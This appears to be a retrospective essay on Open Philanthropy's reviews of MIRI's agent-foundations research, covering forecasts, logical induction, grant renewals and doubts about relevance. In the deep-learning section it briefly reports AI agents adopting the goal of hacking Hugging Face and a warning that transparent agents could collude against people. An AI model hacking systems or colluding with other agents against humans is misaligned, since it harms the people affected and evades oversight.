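Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had predicted the reviews before seeing them. The predictions appear in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), with a warning that they were rough:

| Paper | Chance of "bad" | Chance of "meh" | Chance of "good" | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed the outside reviewer |
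| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer much impressed |
| Delayed answers | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers critical |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares's predictions were broadly right, but two were clearly wrong. The proof-checker paper did much better than he expected. He had also said that serious technical flaws would be a surprise, but one reviewer found several problems in the proofs about delayed answers, and MIRI had to publish clarifications.

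MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. One reason, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, was that the ideas that end up in a safe AI system will probably be so simple that a reviewer thinks "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw complicated proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused.

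If that is right, the time a student would take to reproduce a result is the wrong thing to measure. But nearly all easy results are unimportant, so simplicity is hardly evidence of importance. The argument also undercuts the favourable review of the proof-checker paper, since the reviewer praised the paper partly for being difficult.

Soares agreed that the papers on coherence and delays were not compelling separately. MIRI was interested in how they fitted together. A good reasoner about unproved mathematics should respect logic, for example by never giving two mutually exclusive claims a combined probability above 1. It should also learn from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π, it considers a distant digit as likely to be 3 as 5. MIRI had found that the most straightforward way of achieving either ability ruled out the other.

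That conflict was the result MIRI had originally submitted. The reviewers then assessed the two papers separately. In a discussion of a MIRI fundraising post, Soares called this an honest miscommunication and accepted some of the blame. Midway through the process, Dewey had written a summary of MIRI's views that revealed many misunderstandings, and Soares regretted not asking for one much sooner.

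Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who donated to MIRI that year, thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. The hard part of such work can be turning a vague worry into a mathematical question, which may then be easy to answer. A supervised student also usually works in a field whose questions others have already framed. Cotton-Barratt would have been delighted if a bright student, told only to work on AI safety, had come back with MIRI's results.

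Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had also considered the framing. For instance, one had asked why the properties defined in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones, and had found no good reason in the paper. Cotton-Barratt accepted the point, but the two still disagreed about how much benefit of the doubt to give researchers who had not clearly explained why their work was valuable.

### Telling hidden progress from no progress

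Gregory Lewis, commenting on the same post, thought the simplest explanation was that MIRI's research was not very good. He thought the review had been about as fair as MIRI could expect, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before.

MIRI's warning implies that unimpressed reviewers are weak evidence against its research. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that an agenda has made real progress. If reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of agendas that had made real progress and 90% of those that had not, an unimpressed reviewer should lower the donor's estimate only to 47%. If they would be unimpressed by only 40% of agendas that had made real progress, the estimate should fall to 31%. The donor therefore needs to know how often experts fail to recognise real progress, and MIRI could not prove that this happens often.

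One test for hidden progress is whether people become more favourable as they learn more about MIRI's work. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about the work, but people also spend longer on ideas they find promising. Dewey studied the agenda for 100 hours and was not convinced, which is evidence against hidden progress, although the misunderstandings weaken it.

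A better test is whether work that outsiders dismissed leads to something they recognise as good. In response to the reviews, MIRI (2016) argued that the papers on coherence and delays had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result that it was still writing up and that outside experts would soon be able to read.

Lewis also made a prediction, betting $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable.

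### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It therefore gives the claim "the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of π is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, even though nobody knows the digit and a sensible person would put the probability at about 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, with the current probability as the share's price. Meanwhile, a slower process keeps proving theorems. Very roughly, the prices form a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

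Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for claims that a distant digit of π is 7. A trader who sells one share in each claim receives 20 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. If this went on forever, the trader's profits would be unlimited, so the prices have to approach 10 cents. The same criterion also forces the prices to be consistent with logical relationships, so logical induction combines the two abilities that had seemed to conflict.

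The algorithm often learns to predict which statements are true long before it can prove them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into paradoxes of self-reference. But the criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so a logical inductor can misprice a particular claim for a very long time. Reviewers had made a similar objection to "Inductive Coherence", which guarantees little about a system that must act after limited thinking.

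Later theorists have thought highly of the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, presents it as a way for an AI system to estimate, before it can prove the answer, whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate. This is good evidence that MIRI had made mathematical progress that the first review largely missed, but much weaker evidence that the progress makes AI safer.

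### The 2017 renewal

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate. One reason was that Open Philanthropy had since made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. But the decision was largely due to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

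Lewis lost the bet, and the $1,000 went to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. The new review mainly strengthened the case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. Such a chance can matter more than the average opinion to a funder that relies on rare large successes.

One enthusiastic reviewer is weaker evidence if the donor asked many people. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer has a 20% chance of being impressed if the progress is real and a 10% chance otherwise. If the donor asks only one reviewer, a favourable review would raise the estimated probability of real progress from 50% to 67%. Suppose instead that the donor asks 13 people independently and hears only that at least one was impressed. The chance of that is about 95% with real progress and 75% without it, so the estimate should rise only to 56%.

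Open Philanthropy had a stronger case than this, because the new reviewer had assessed a better result than most of the earlier results. But Open Philanthropy did not publish the review or the reviewer's name, so outsiders could not judge the reasoning behind the larger grant as they could with the first grant.

The size of later grants is an even poorer guide to the quality of the research. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $7.7 million, an amount based on a committee's combined judgements. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little.

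### The case against relevance

Dewey explained the doubts about relevance in more detail in 2017. Dewey understood MIRI to be arguing that developers need a satisfying theory of how a very capable AI system should reason before they design one. According to this argument, developers without that theory will make many design mistakes, even small mistakes could be catastrophic, and people may be unable to correct the system once it is running.

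Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would solve these problems. Dewey knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to design or fix a real AI system. The best-known such theory, AIXI, describes an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, which is much less than MIRI was hoping for. A practical system would also have to approximate any ideal theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

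Dewey also thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such systems would not have to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a rough understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. If that approach worked, MIRI's theories would add little.

Dewey estimated that a mature version of MIRI's theories would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if those researchers did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once other research was taken into account. Soares replied that small early decisions can have lasting effects. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose a way of marking the end of a piece of text that was still causing security flaws decades later.

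AI researchers' lack of interest also influenced Dewey's estimate, but Dewey was cautious about relying on it. MIRI's decision theory had also gained few supporters in its own field, even though a few philosophers who had studied it seriously convinced Dewey that it was a significant advance.

Dewey still wanted somebody to fund the work. Few other funders would have supported it, so the money could make a large difference if the work turned out to matter. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose, so he could value its research without wanting it to grow.

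### The deep-learning forecast ten years later

In 2016 the advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks far more likely. Levine describes AI agents that write and run code and carry out complex projects, and in July 2026 hundreds of them adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face.

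The forecast has held up well so far. Developers have aligned and monitored these systems mainly with empirical methods such as RLHF and probes, while logical induction has most clearly influenced other theoretical work.

The advisers were not neutral, however, because all four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed research closer to ordinary machine learning. One internal reviewer recommended work by Christiano and Steinhardt as a better approach to reasoning with limited computing power, but admitted that the list was "very biased". Christiano and Amodei then helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, so they partly made their own forecast come true.

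The spread of AI agents has also given some of the old theory a possible use. Levine explains a theorem by researchers including Yudkowsky and Christiano about a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots that can read each other's code do cooperate, even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally do better by betraying the other. Levine thinks such games are a natural model for dealings between AI agents, and warns that agents might use the same transparency to collude against people. Applying the theorem to large neural networks would require proofs about their behaviour, which are very hard to get.

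### MIRI's own grades

MIRI also graded its own progress each year and compared the grades with its predictions. MIRI (2017) gives these results, with the predictions in brackets:

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Sizable (modest) | Sizable (sizable) |
| Decision theory | Modest (modest) | Modest (modest) |
| Reasoning about similar or smarter agents | Modest (modest) | Modest to strong (limited) |
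| Tolerance of errors | Limited (modest) | Limited (modest) |
| Specifying values | Limited (limited) | Weak to modest (modest) |

Five of the ten grades matched the predictions, two were better and three were worse. The grades are more credible because MIRI recorded disappointments. They also show, as a count of papers would not, that MIRI made most of its 2016 progress on reasoning, although it had planned to focus more on tolerating errors and specifying values. MIRI explained that the newer work was still very preliminary and that writing up results had taken longer than planned.

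These grades measure how well MIRI predicted its own opinion of its work, though, and the scale has no outside reference point. MIRI called its 2015 progress on logical uncertainty "sizable", but Open Philanthropy's reviewers, who read mostly work on that subject from 2015 and early 2016, were largely unimpressed. Outside experts could have made the grades more useful by applying the same scale without seeing MIRI's marks.

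### Reviewing an empirical agenda in the same way

A comparison with empirical research would need a similar review of an empirical agenda. The Google DeepMind team's critical tests of sparse autoencoders do not qualify, because the team evaluated its own method and did not ask outsiders how much research it had produced for its budget.

Without that kind of review, nobody can tell whether one to three years of a student's work is unusually little. Outside professors might say much the same about five recent papers by new members of an interpretability team, especially if they judged each paper separately and had little interest in AI safety. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers came close to providing a baseline. The adviser described most AI safety research as relatively speculative and rated the proof-checker paper about as promising as other proposals. The reviewers liked that paper best,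 so the others may well have been below average.

A donor who has only the MIRI review knows the weaknesses of MIRI's agenda in detail but little about those of competing agendas, and could easily mistake this gap in knowledge for a difference in quality.
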